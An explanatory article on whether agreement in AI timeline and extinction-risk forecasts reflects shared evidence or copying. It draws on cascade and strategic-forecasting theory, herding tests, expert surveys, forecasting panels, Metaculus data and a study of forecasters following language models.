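# Herding and deference in expert and community beliefs about AI timelines and risk

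## How can people come to agree without independent evidence?

An AI timeline is a person's forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. A risk estimate is a stated probability, often called p(doom), that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Estimates of both kinds often shift together across surveys, forecasting sites and online communities. People then cite the shift itself as evidence, reasoning that if so many informed people now expect AGI sooner, it probably is coming sooner.

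Whether that inference works depends on what produced the agreement. A striking new AI system can change thousands of people's views in the same week without any of them copying another. Agreement that comes from such common evidence counts for roughly as much as the evidence itself, plus whatever care each person took in reading it. People can also agree because they copied others. And a survey average can change without anyone changing their mind, because the survey happened to reach different people.

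Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, regardless of their arguments. Someone who knows little about machine learning will probably forecast better by deferring a bit to people who know more. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, while their all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others think. Readers can overcount opinions when people publish their all-things-considered views and readers take them for independent impressions. For example, if nine people got their date from a tenth, a reader who counts ten opinions has overcounted by nine.

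### Information cascades

Perfectly rational people with no wish to conform can still come to agree without independent evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed this with models in which people choose in turn, seeing what earlier people chose but not why.

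Suppose people take turns betting on whether some AI milestone will arrive by 2035, and the odds start out even. Each person has a private signal, "yes" or "no", which is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. The first person bets on her signal, so the second can infer it from her bet. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same bet. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he is indifferent. Assume that indifferent people go with their own signal. The first two bets then reveal both people's signals.

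Say both bet yes. Two "yes" signals occur with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the milestone will arrive and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it won't, so the public belief in "yes" is now 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. The third person has a "no" signal, which lowers her belief to 0.70. That is still better than even, so she bets yes. She would have bet yes with either signal, so her bet gives the fourth person no information, and he faces the same choice she did. He bets yes too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so later choices add no information.

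The cascade can easily be wrong. The first two signals are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they cancel, and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore 9/58, or about 15.5%. Cascades also start early, and the chance that none has begun after ten bets is only about 1.3%. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, indifferent people toss a coin, which makes the second bet less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 24.7%. If a hundred people pooled their signals instead, they would almost never get the answer wrong.

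The public belief is 0.845 after the second "yes" and still 0.845 after the hundredth. An onlooker who mistook the hundred bets for independent judgements would be almost certain. Banerjee gives a starker example with two restaurants. Diners initially lean very slightly (51 to 49) towards restaurant A. Of a hundred diners, 99 have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she follows the initial lean and chooses A, as does everyone after her. If she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B and so would everyone else. Each person who joins the crowd does what is best for herself, but her choice doesn't reveal her private signal to the people behind her.

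Who speaks first matters a lot. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a case where everyone knows that the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. The second person defers to her even when his own signal disagrees, and everyone ends up relying on her signal alone. With the numbers above, the crowd would be wrong nearly 30% of the time instead of 15.5%, only because the first person had better information. According to the survey, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected opinion from settling the matter before the others had given theirs.

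Cascades are also fragile. If a single "no" signal of ordinary quality becomes public after a hundred people have bet yes, the public belief drops from 0.845 to 0.70. The next person with a private "no" is then at even odds and acts on it. Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. In one example in the survey, there is a 5% chance that the right answer has flipped, yet the crowd reverses itself a little over 9% of the time. A sudden swing in opinion is therefore weak evidence that strong news arrived, since the old consensus may have rested on little information.

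Some of this behavior also appears in experiments. The survey cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own signals, and music-download experiments in which people could see what earlier users had picked. When the experimenters ran several separate music markets, the popularity rankings were largely unrelated from one market to another.

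### Why probabilities and reasons help

The strict model needs coarse choices. A bet on yes or no throws away nearly everything about the belief behind it. Let the third person announce a probability and the cascade never forms: with a "no" signal she says 0.70, with a "yes" signal she says 0.93, and anyone who knows what she had already seen can tell which signal she had. Bikhchandani and colleagues state the general condition in their survey. As long as each action responds even slightly to the private signal, later people can recover the signal and learning continues. (Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options and still produces cascades, but only because a near miss there pays nothing, so nobody gains by shading a choice slightly towards their own information.)

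This helps AI forecasting, where people often give full distributions, but less than it might seem to. The survey works through a case in which people must pick a number from an evenly spaced menu and pay a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. With 70% signals and a menu of 0, ½ and 1, the first person picks ½ whatever her signal, because the expected penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the signal. Her choice therefore reveals nothing, and everyone after her does the same. Five options instead of three cut the eventual error from 0.5 to below 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, a menu of 49 options does no better than a menu of three. Many risk estimates are round numbers based on weak evidence, and a person torn between "10%" and "20%" may well settle on whichever figure is already in circulation. Career moves and grants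 are even coarser indicators of what people believe.

Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that rational people choosing in sequence between two options are sure to reach the truth eventually only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, so that the next person might always have enough evidence to go against the crowd. Even then, learning can continue so slowly that an observer could not tell it from a cascade.

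A bare probability also doesn't show how much of it came from other people. Listeners can infer the third bettor's "no" signal from her 0.70 only if they know that she had seen two people bet yes. In an online community, hardly anybody knows who has read whom, and one influential source can be counted several times. Giving reasons avoids this problem. If she says that two people before her bet yes but that her own evidence points the other way, listeners can combine all three signals correctly. Stating an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered view has much the same effect.

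### Reputations and prizes

People in a cascade act sincerely on their beliefs, but forecasters may also state forecasts that differ from their beliefs because they care how the forecasts make them look. Economists who test for herding define it as stating a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own information supports. Anti-herding means stating a forecast further from the consensus than that information supports.

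Scharfstein and Stein gave an early account of the first in 1990. In their model, some managers receive informative signals and others receive uninformative ones, and no manager knows which kind he has. Informative signals tend to match because they track the same truth, so a manager who contradicts the one before him risks looking as if his own signal is uninformative. If he wants an employer to think he is able, he copies the earlier manager. Banerjee points out that this kind of herding needs only two people and comes from distorted incentives, which are absent from his own model.

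Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found a reason to shade a forecast that doesn't even require a second forecaster. Take an invented case. The public expects AGI in 2050. A forecaster has private information that points to 2030, and it is exactly as precise as the public's. An honest forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = w × signal + (1 − w) × public expectation, where w = τ/(τ + ν)

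Here τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the public expectation. The two precisions are equal, so w is ½ and the honest forecast is 2040.

Now suppose she wants to look well informed, and her audience assumes her forecast is honest. When AGI arrives, they will infer her signal from her forecast and see how close it was. If she says 2040, they will infer a signal of 2030. But she thinks 2040 is the best guess, so she expects a signal of 2030 to look ten years too early. She would rather they believed her signal was 2040. Someone with that signal would honestly forecast 2045, so she says 2045. The weight on her signal in the formula has fallen from w to w², from a half to a quarter.

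An audience that knows about this temptation will correct for it, so the trick stops working. But the forecaster still won't reveal her exact signal, because any forecast that let the audience recover it would revive the temptation. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts become vague instead. In the simplest equilibrium that still conveys information, the forecaster has just two messages, "sooner than the public thinks" and "later". If the public expectation and the signal each have a standard deviation of 20 years, those messages amount to about 2039 and 2061, and she says 2039 whether her signal was 2030 or 2049. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) write in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that she can credibly communicate the direction of her signal but not its intensity. Her forecast is no longer biased towards the consensus, but it contains much less information than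 she has.

Prizes instead push forecasts away from the public expectation. In a winner-take-all contest with many entrants, those who name the right date split the prize. Most rivals will cluster around 2050, since they all give the public expectation some weight. If the forecaster names a date slightly earlier than her honest 2040, she barely lowers her chance of being right, because her probability curve is flat at its peak, but she would share the prize with noticeably fewer people. When everybody reasons this way, the weight on the private signal settles at (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν. With equal precisions, that weight is about 0.618, and she forecasts 2038.

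Which pressure is stronger depends on the forecaster's situation. In the combined model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters report truthfully only when the two pressures balance exactly. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own talent than the audience does. Forecasters who are confident of their ability have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because better-informed people do differ from it more. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Lamont finding that older economic forecasters deviate more. Forecasters would report honestly under a scoring rule that was fixed in advance and rewarded only accuracy.

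These models fit AI timelines loosely at best, because the audience has to form its opinion of a forecaster long before it learns whether the forecast was right. Theory doesn't settle whether this makes forecasters more conservative or more likely to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss earlier models in which the audience judges people without seeing the outcome. People are conservative in Brandenburger and Polak's model, but in Prendergast and Stole's, managers exaggerate to signal their talent.

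### Testing for herding

Similar forecasts are poor evidence of copying. Honest forecasters who share the same public information will also make similar forecasts, and these will vary less than the outcomes do. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herding. A useful test has to distinguish copying from shared evidence.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati published a test for herding in 2006. It measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that were also above the actual outcome, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that were also below the outcome. The average of the two shares is the statistic S. A forecaster who states her honest median should be too high half the time and too low half the time, wherever the consensus is, so S should be 0.5. Suppose the consensus is 2050 and her honest median is 2030, but she publishes 2040.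 She believes the outcome will probably come before 2040, so her forecast, which is below the consensus, will fall below the outcome less than half the time. This pushes S below 0.5, which indicates herding. If she publishes 2020 instead, her forecast will fall below the outcome more than half the time, and S rises above 0.5, which indicates anti-herding.

Averaging the two rates cancels the effect of shocks common to all forecasts. If a general delay makes outcomes come later than expected, forecasts above the consensus might overshoot only 30% of the time, while forecasts below it undershoot 70% of the time, but the average is still 0.5. Shared optimism cancels in the same way, so the test is better suited to detecting copying than a simple measure of spread.

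The S test cannot detect sensible deference. As Allayioti and Garratt describe the test in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, an analyst's private forecast already draws on what other analysts have published. Somebody who defers heavily to the consensus for good reasons, and honestly reports her all-things-considered view, will therefore score 0.5. S detects forecasts that lean on the consensus more than they should, whether from strategy or misjudgement. If enough people in a community deferred sensibly, they would all end up relying on the same few signals, and S would not show it.

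Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati applied the test to financial analysts' earnings forecasts and found anti-herding. The analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, by economically large amounts, which seemed to them a strategic choice rather than overconfidence. In *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) applied the same test to more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would begin. S ranged from 0.55 in Canada to 0.65 in Japan and was significantly above 0.5 in every case, which indicates anti-herding. Because forecasters submit at the same time and may not know the current consensus, the researchers also ran the test against the previous period's consensus and still found anti-herding. In Canada and the United States, the forecasters who anti-herded most were the least accurate.

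However, Jegadeesh and Kim concluded in *Do Analysts Herd?* that analysts do herd in their stock recommendations, more so at larger brokerages. They found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst moves away from the consensus than when one moves towards it, as they would if investors discounted recommendations that follow the consensus. One possible reason this result differs from the one for earnings forecasts is that a forecast is a number, while a recommendation is a choice among a few labels such as buy, hold and sell, and cascade theory predicts that cascades are more likely when choices are coarse. The two tests also differ, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

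Whether a test finds herding can also depend on what forecasters are assumed to have seen. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar up to 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. Roughly 77% of individual S values were above 0.5. A different test, based on whether forecasters later revise towards the consensus, indicated herding in nearly nine cases out of ten if forecasters were assumed to know the current consensus. The figure fell below half if they were assumed to know only an older one. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views and noise. They also find signs that forecasters overreact to news, which could push S above 0.5 even if no one is being strategic. Most of this literature concerns single-number forecasts, but *Herding in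 Probabilistic Forecasts*, in the journal *Management Science*, covers probabilistic ones, which AI forecasters give more often.

None of these results carries over directly to AGI. Computing S requires knowing which side of each forecast the outcome fell on, and AGI dates have no outcomes yet. Waiting for the early forecasts to expire doesn't help much, because every forecast settled that way was too early. On most definitions, a forecast of 2025 has already proved too early, but nobody can say whether 2045 is too early or too late. Researchers could run the test on AI questions that resolve within months, such as benchmark scores, but a forecaster who thinks independently about next quarter's benchmarks might still take her AGI date from somebody else.

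## Why did AI researchers' survey answers change?

Nobody can yet check predicted AGI dates against outcomes, so most of the evidence has to come from how people's answers change over time. The longest record is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts first ran it in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2022 and 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

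The survey covers two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Forecast year | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
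| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, also put human-level AI at 2060, so opinion seems to have been flat until 2022. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the dates have not moved back.

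AI Impacts calculates these dates by combining all the respondents' answers. Half the respondents give the number of years within which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents thought HLMI was 90% likely by 2047 and the other half thought it was 10% likely, the reported date would be 2047, even though nobody thought HLMI was 50% likely by then.

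Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. He pooled the two milestones, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and used curves that passed exactly through each person's points. The 50% date became 2073. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, and the change of curve made hardly any difference. He also found that respondents disagreed so much that, on the curves he fitted to their answers, the middle half put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

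### What moved the dates in 2023?

Changes in who answered explain little of the shift, at least on the characteristics that AI Impacts measured. The 2022 survey went to authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences and those from the new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. Their dates for full automation differed by about six years, compared with a shift of 48 years between the surveys. The difference by region was larger for HLMI, with researchers who took their first degree in Asia expecting it about 11 years sooner than everyone else. But even going from a sample with no such researchers to one made up entirely of them would move the date by less than the 13 years observed.

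Question wording strongly affects answers, but AI Impacts used the same wording for these milestones in both years and assigned the variants at random. In 2023, people asked for probabilities at fixed years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, compared with 17 years for people asked for years at fixed probabilities. Among people asked for years, answers fell by about 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), which is too large a drop to be sampling noise.

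The wording effects do show that people hold these dates loosely. In the 2023 results, full automation of labour comes 69 years after HLMI, yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the automation question came after questions about particular jobs, including one about which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Either difference might matter, but it's hard to see how they could justify a gap of seven decades. The automation date also moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI was advancing, but those figures rest on only about 100 and 200 answers. A little new evidence or social influence could probably move an answer like this by a decade. According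 to Adamczewski, the HLMI result has been far more widely reported than the automation one, so people who defer to "what AI researchers think" are mostly deferring to the earlier of two inconsistent answers.

The obvious evidence that researchers shared is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. If it drove the change, answers about language tasks should have moved more than answers about robotics, and on the whole they did. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the 50% date moved about six years earlier for writing a bestselling novel or story, and about five years earlier for answering questions that have no settled answer. Dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO hardly changed, but the date for a robot winning a five-kilometre street race moved over three years earlier. Across all 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved only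 one year earlier, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Researchers revised their general picture of AI far more than their forecasts for particular tasks. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a small change in the expected pace of progress moves distant dates the most, but we would also expect it if researchers had picked up a general sense that AI was coming sooner.

Respondents could not have copied one another within the survey, because each answered alone through a private link and could not see anyone else's answers. The invitation did link to earlier results, but anyone who anchored on those would have stayed near 2060. Respondents could still have been influenced by what they read and heard beforehand. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Many of the rest presumably came up with an answer on the spot,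 partly from what colleagues and newspapers had been saying for months, so a thousand answers given separately could still draw on the same few articles. On balance, ChatGPT seems the most likely cause of the shift, but the survey can't distinguish researchers who tried the system and changed their minds from those who noticed that other people had.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Risk estimates did not change along with timelines. The median respondent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, AI Impacts added questions specifically about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The medians on these were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and did not change in 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

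Medians can hide movement when people answer in round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These declines are some evidence against copying, because in 2023 many prominent scientists signed public letters warning about AI, including one that named extinction as a risk. If researchers had been taking their views from the signatories, their risk estimates should have gone up.

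Critics have mostly objected to the level of these estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the framing of the questions and AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy, had biased the 2023 results towards alarm. Only 15% of the people invited took part. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't bothered to open the survey.

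Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She argued that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each so that people other than enthusiasts would also take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions were the least worried of all, the median answer would still be 5%.

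Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, and their median was also 5%. This rules out activists as the source of the headline figure, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people answered, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

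A steady bias would not explain a change between surveys. A more basic worry is that "5%" may not mean much. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing example odds of rare events. Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was tiny would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people have a reason for choosing 5% over 2% or 15%.

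### Do the worried know more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or done no more than hear of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which doesn't match its own results.)

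The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The correlations are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

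Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People who learn the arguments may well find them convincing. But people who join a community can also pick up its beliefs along with its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, where they would have encountered both the terms and the worry. Others may have started reading the research because they were already worried. Any of these three explanations would produce a correlation between knowing the research and being worried.

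In a small experiment within the survey, participants read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, and then rated the same statements again. Their views barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, we might expect a larger change, although a five-minute reading is a weak test and only 87 people got that far.

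### Asking the same people twice

A better way to study changes of mind is to survey the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to forecast how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

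The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so new recruits can't have caused the rise. 74% of participants ended up within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down by more, so the large changes nearly cancelled out. If participants had rushed to follow a new consensus, or had all read the year's news the same way, the changes would have been more lopsided.

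One hint of deference is that the gap between superforecasters and experts halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, because the superforecasters moved more. They could have been deferring to the experts, whose earlier forecasts the institute had published. They could equally have started out too sceptical and had more to learn from the same events. Two sets of numbers can't distinguish these explanations, but a panel that also recorded people's reasons and what they had read in between could help.

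In the 2026 round, the institute also asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The experts' date is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though HLMI also covers physical work and ought to be harder. Different people answered the two surveys under different conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether opinion has moved.

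The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. This question can be scored without an objective test for AGI, but each forecaster has to consider when her peers will be convinced. If she expects AGI in 2032 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it, she should answer 2037.

This format has already caused one mistake. An earlier round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that each scenario best matched what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Critics, including the blogger titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the expected share of votes for a scenario is not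 the probability that it will happen. A panellist who is sure rapid progress won't happen, but expects 23% of her colleagues to say it did, would answer 23%. The institute accepted the point and revised both its report and the post.

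## Do Metaculus users and prominent forecasters copy one another?

Unlike survey respondents, who answer alone, users of the forecasting site Metaculus can usually see the crowd's forecast before making their own. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It hides this figure for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. Users can also choose to hide it, and forecasts by bots don't count towards it by default.

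Metaculus' scoring rule gives users no reason to enter a forecast closer to the crowd's, or further from it, than what they believe. In an example from its *Scores FAQ*, a user who believes something is 80% likely can expect 28 points for entering 80%, 24 for 70% and 21 for 90%. But the rule rewards accuracy from any source, so someone who knows nothing about a question and trusts the community prediction does best by entering it. Metaculus acknowledges that constant copying would earn decent scores, because the community median scores better than most of the people who contribute to it. It therefore hides the community prediction for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions.

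These incentives hardly apply to AGI dates. The older of the site's two main AGI questions opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If the milestone arrived in 2030, ten years of excellent forecasts would earn about an eighteenth of the usual points, so either careful work or copying gains a forecaster few points. Metaculus also seems to have hidden the community prediction for only the first two days, so nearly all of the roughly 1,700 people who have answered could see it before forecasting.

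### How the AGI dates moved

The older question is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school maths exam and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The other is about "general" AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, a system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score highly on two benchmarks, one of exam questions (MMLU) and one of programming problems (APPS). A system could do all this and still be unable to replace human workers.

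The medians below come from the news site The Decoder, saved copies of the general question on Longterm Wiki, and the December 2024 and October 2025 versions of Metaculus' page for the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
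| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| Around early 2025 | – | mid-2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |

The dates have also moved later. The median on one of the site's AGI questions went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021.

The passage of time would explain why the weak question's median moved ten months later between December 2024 and October 2025, even if the crowd had not lost confidence. In December 2024 the community gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 10 September 2025. Once that day had passed without it, anyone who held the same view had to drop that quarter of the distribution. Their median would then be the old 62.5th percentile, somewhere around early 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was slightly earlier than that.

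New users could also have moved the community prediction. As a rule of thumb, it can change substantially once the number of new forecasts reaches the square root of the number of forecasters. That is about 40 for the 1,554 people who had answered by December 2024, and roughly 150 more joined over the next ten months. When only 298 people had answered an AGI question, the prediction moved from 2043 to 2039 in a single week with fewer than 18 new forecasts. The published median doesn't show whether anyone who had already answered changed their mind.

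### Do forecasts bunch around the median?

A volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked for herding in 626 resolved yes-or-no questions with horizons of less than a year. The analysis used only the first quarter of each question's life, to limit the effect of news. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the forecasts) did not shrink as more users made forecasts, as it would have if later users had mostly copied the median. It averaged 0.19 when a question had two forecasters, 0.22 at four and 0.21 at 32.

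The median also kept moving as forecasters joined, shifting by an average of 11.6 percentage points as a question went from two forecasters to four, 9.4 points from four to eight, 7.2 from eight to 16, and 7.4 from 16 to 32. If each newcomer had independently drawn an opinion from a fixed pool, each shift would have been about 70% as large as the one before, and the last would have been about 4 points. The larger-than-expected shifts may reflect news or the extra weight on recent forecasts, but they don't suggest that the crowd stuck to its early answers. The direction of one shift also didn't predict the direction of the next, as it might have if users had been slowly following a few leaders.

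A follow-up comment reported some evidence of copying. Users strongly favour multiples of five, but they also favour the current median when it isn't one. This is compatible with the study's result. If one user in ten entered the median and the rest had a bell-shaped spread of opinions, the interquartile range would be about an eighth narrower than without copying, and it would stay that width however many people joined. The study could have detected copying that increased as the crowd grew, but not copying by a constant share of users.

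We can learn little from either result about forecasts of when AGI will arrive. People who forecast short-term questions soon learn whether they were right, and they can look up polls, prices or deadlines in the meantime. Someone forecasting AGI's arrival has little to check her answer against except other people's answers. The study also left out questions that ask for a date, because the site's public records were too incomplete to score them.

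Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, provides another reason for caution. One of its members gave little weight to Metaculus on AI, mainly because the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on a great many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk. Samotsvety's own estimate of catastrophic risk from AI was 25%, about ten times the figure on Metaculus, so the two groups clearly weren't copying each other. (Users joked that the risk questions have a scoring problem of their own, since nobody loses points if the world ends.)

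An early tally of the site's record gives the complaint some support. On 13 AI questions, the community prediction a year before resolution had a mean squared error of 0.254, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. A separate Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to users with better records scored 0.107. The sample is tiny, but a gap that large suggests casual answers obscured useful information in the plain median. Some of those answers may have been copied and others just careless.

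### Do forecasters copy language models?

People who never look at one another's forecasts can still reach the same view if they all ask the same chatbot. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and dropping the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference. Spiro concludes that asking all three is barely better than asking one.

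That overstates what the correlation shows. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information, because each outcome would give them both the same error. Some of the 0.77 correlation probably reflects shared training data, but some just reflects how hard the questions were.

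Spiro then looked for signs that the human crowd had moved towards the models. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the community prediction just before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But those answers also tended to lie in the direction of the truth, and the crowd could have been moving that way without any influence from the models. After adjusting for this, Spiro found that the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between them, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

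The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also measured the influence of models from 2024 and later, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Another comparison found that the crowd's biases across five subject areas resembled the models' biases before ChatGPT but not afterwards. Copying would produce the opposite pattern, but only 60 questions fell in the later period, and the change could easily be due to chance.

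People also have much better reason to copy AI now. The best model in Spiro's study had nearly twice the community's squared error. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and general chatbots were only about six months behind. A user who consults these systems will probably become more accurate, but if most users do so, the median will contain fewer independent opinions than there are forecasters.

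### Why did named forecasters change direction together?

Forecasts published under people's own names show whether individuals changed their minds. A compilation from April 2026 covered people who had given at least two dated AGI forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts to earlier dates. During 2025, nearly all of those who revised moved to later dates, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The one exception was Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised, including the compiler, moved to earlier dates.

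The compiler grouped the forecasts into four dates and had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. The definitions of AGI ranged from a superhuman coder to the automation of 99% of remote work. People who haven't changed their minds have less reason to publish an update, so the compilation may make opinion look more unanimous than it was. The compiler also openly deferred to other people by treating their past revisions as a reason to revise again.

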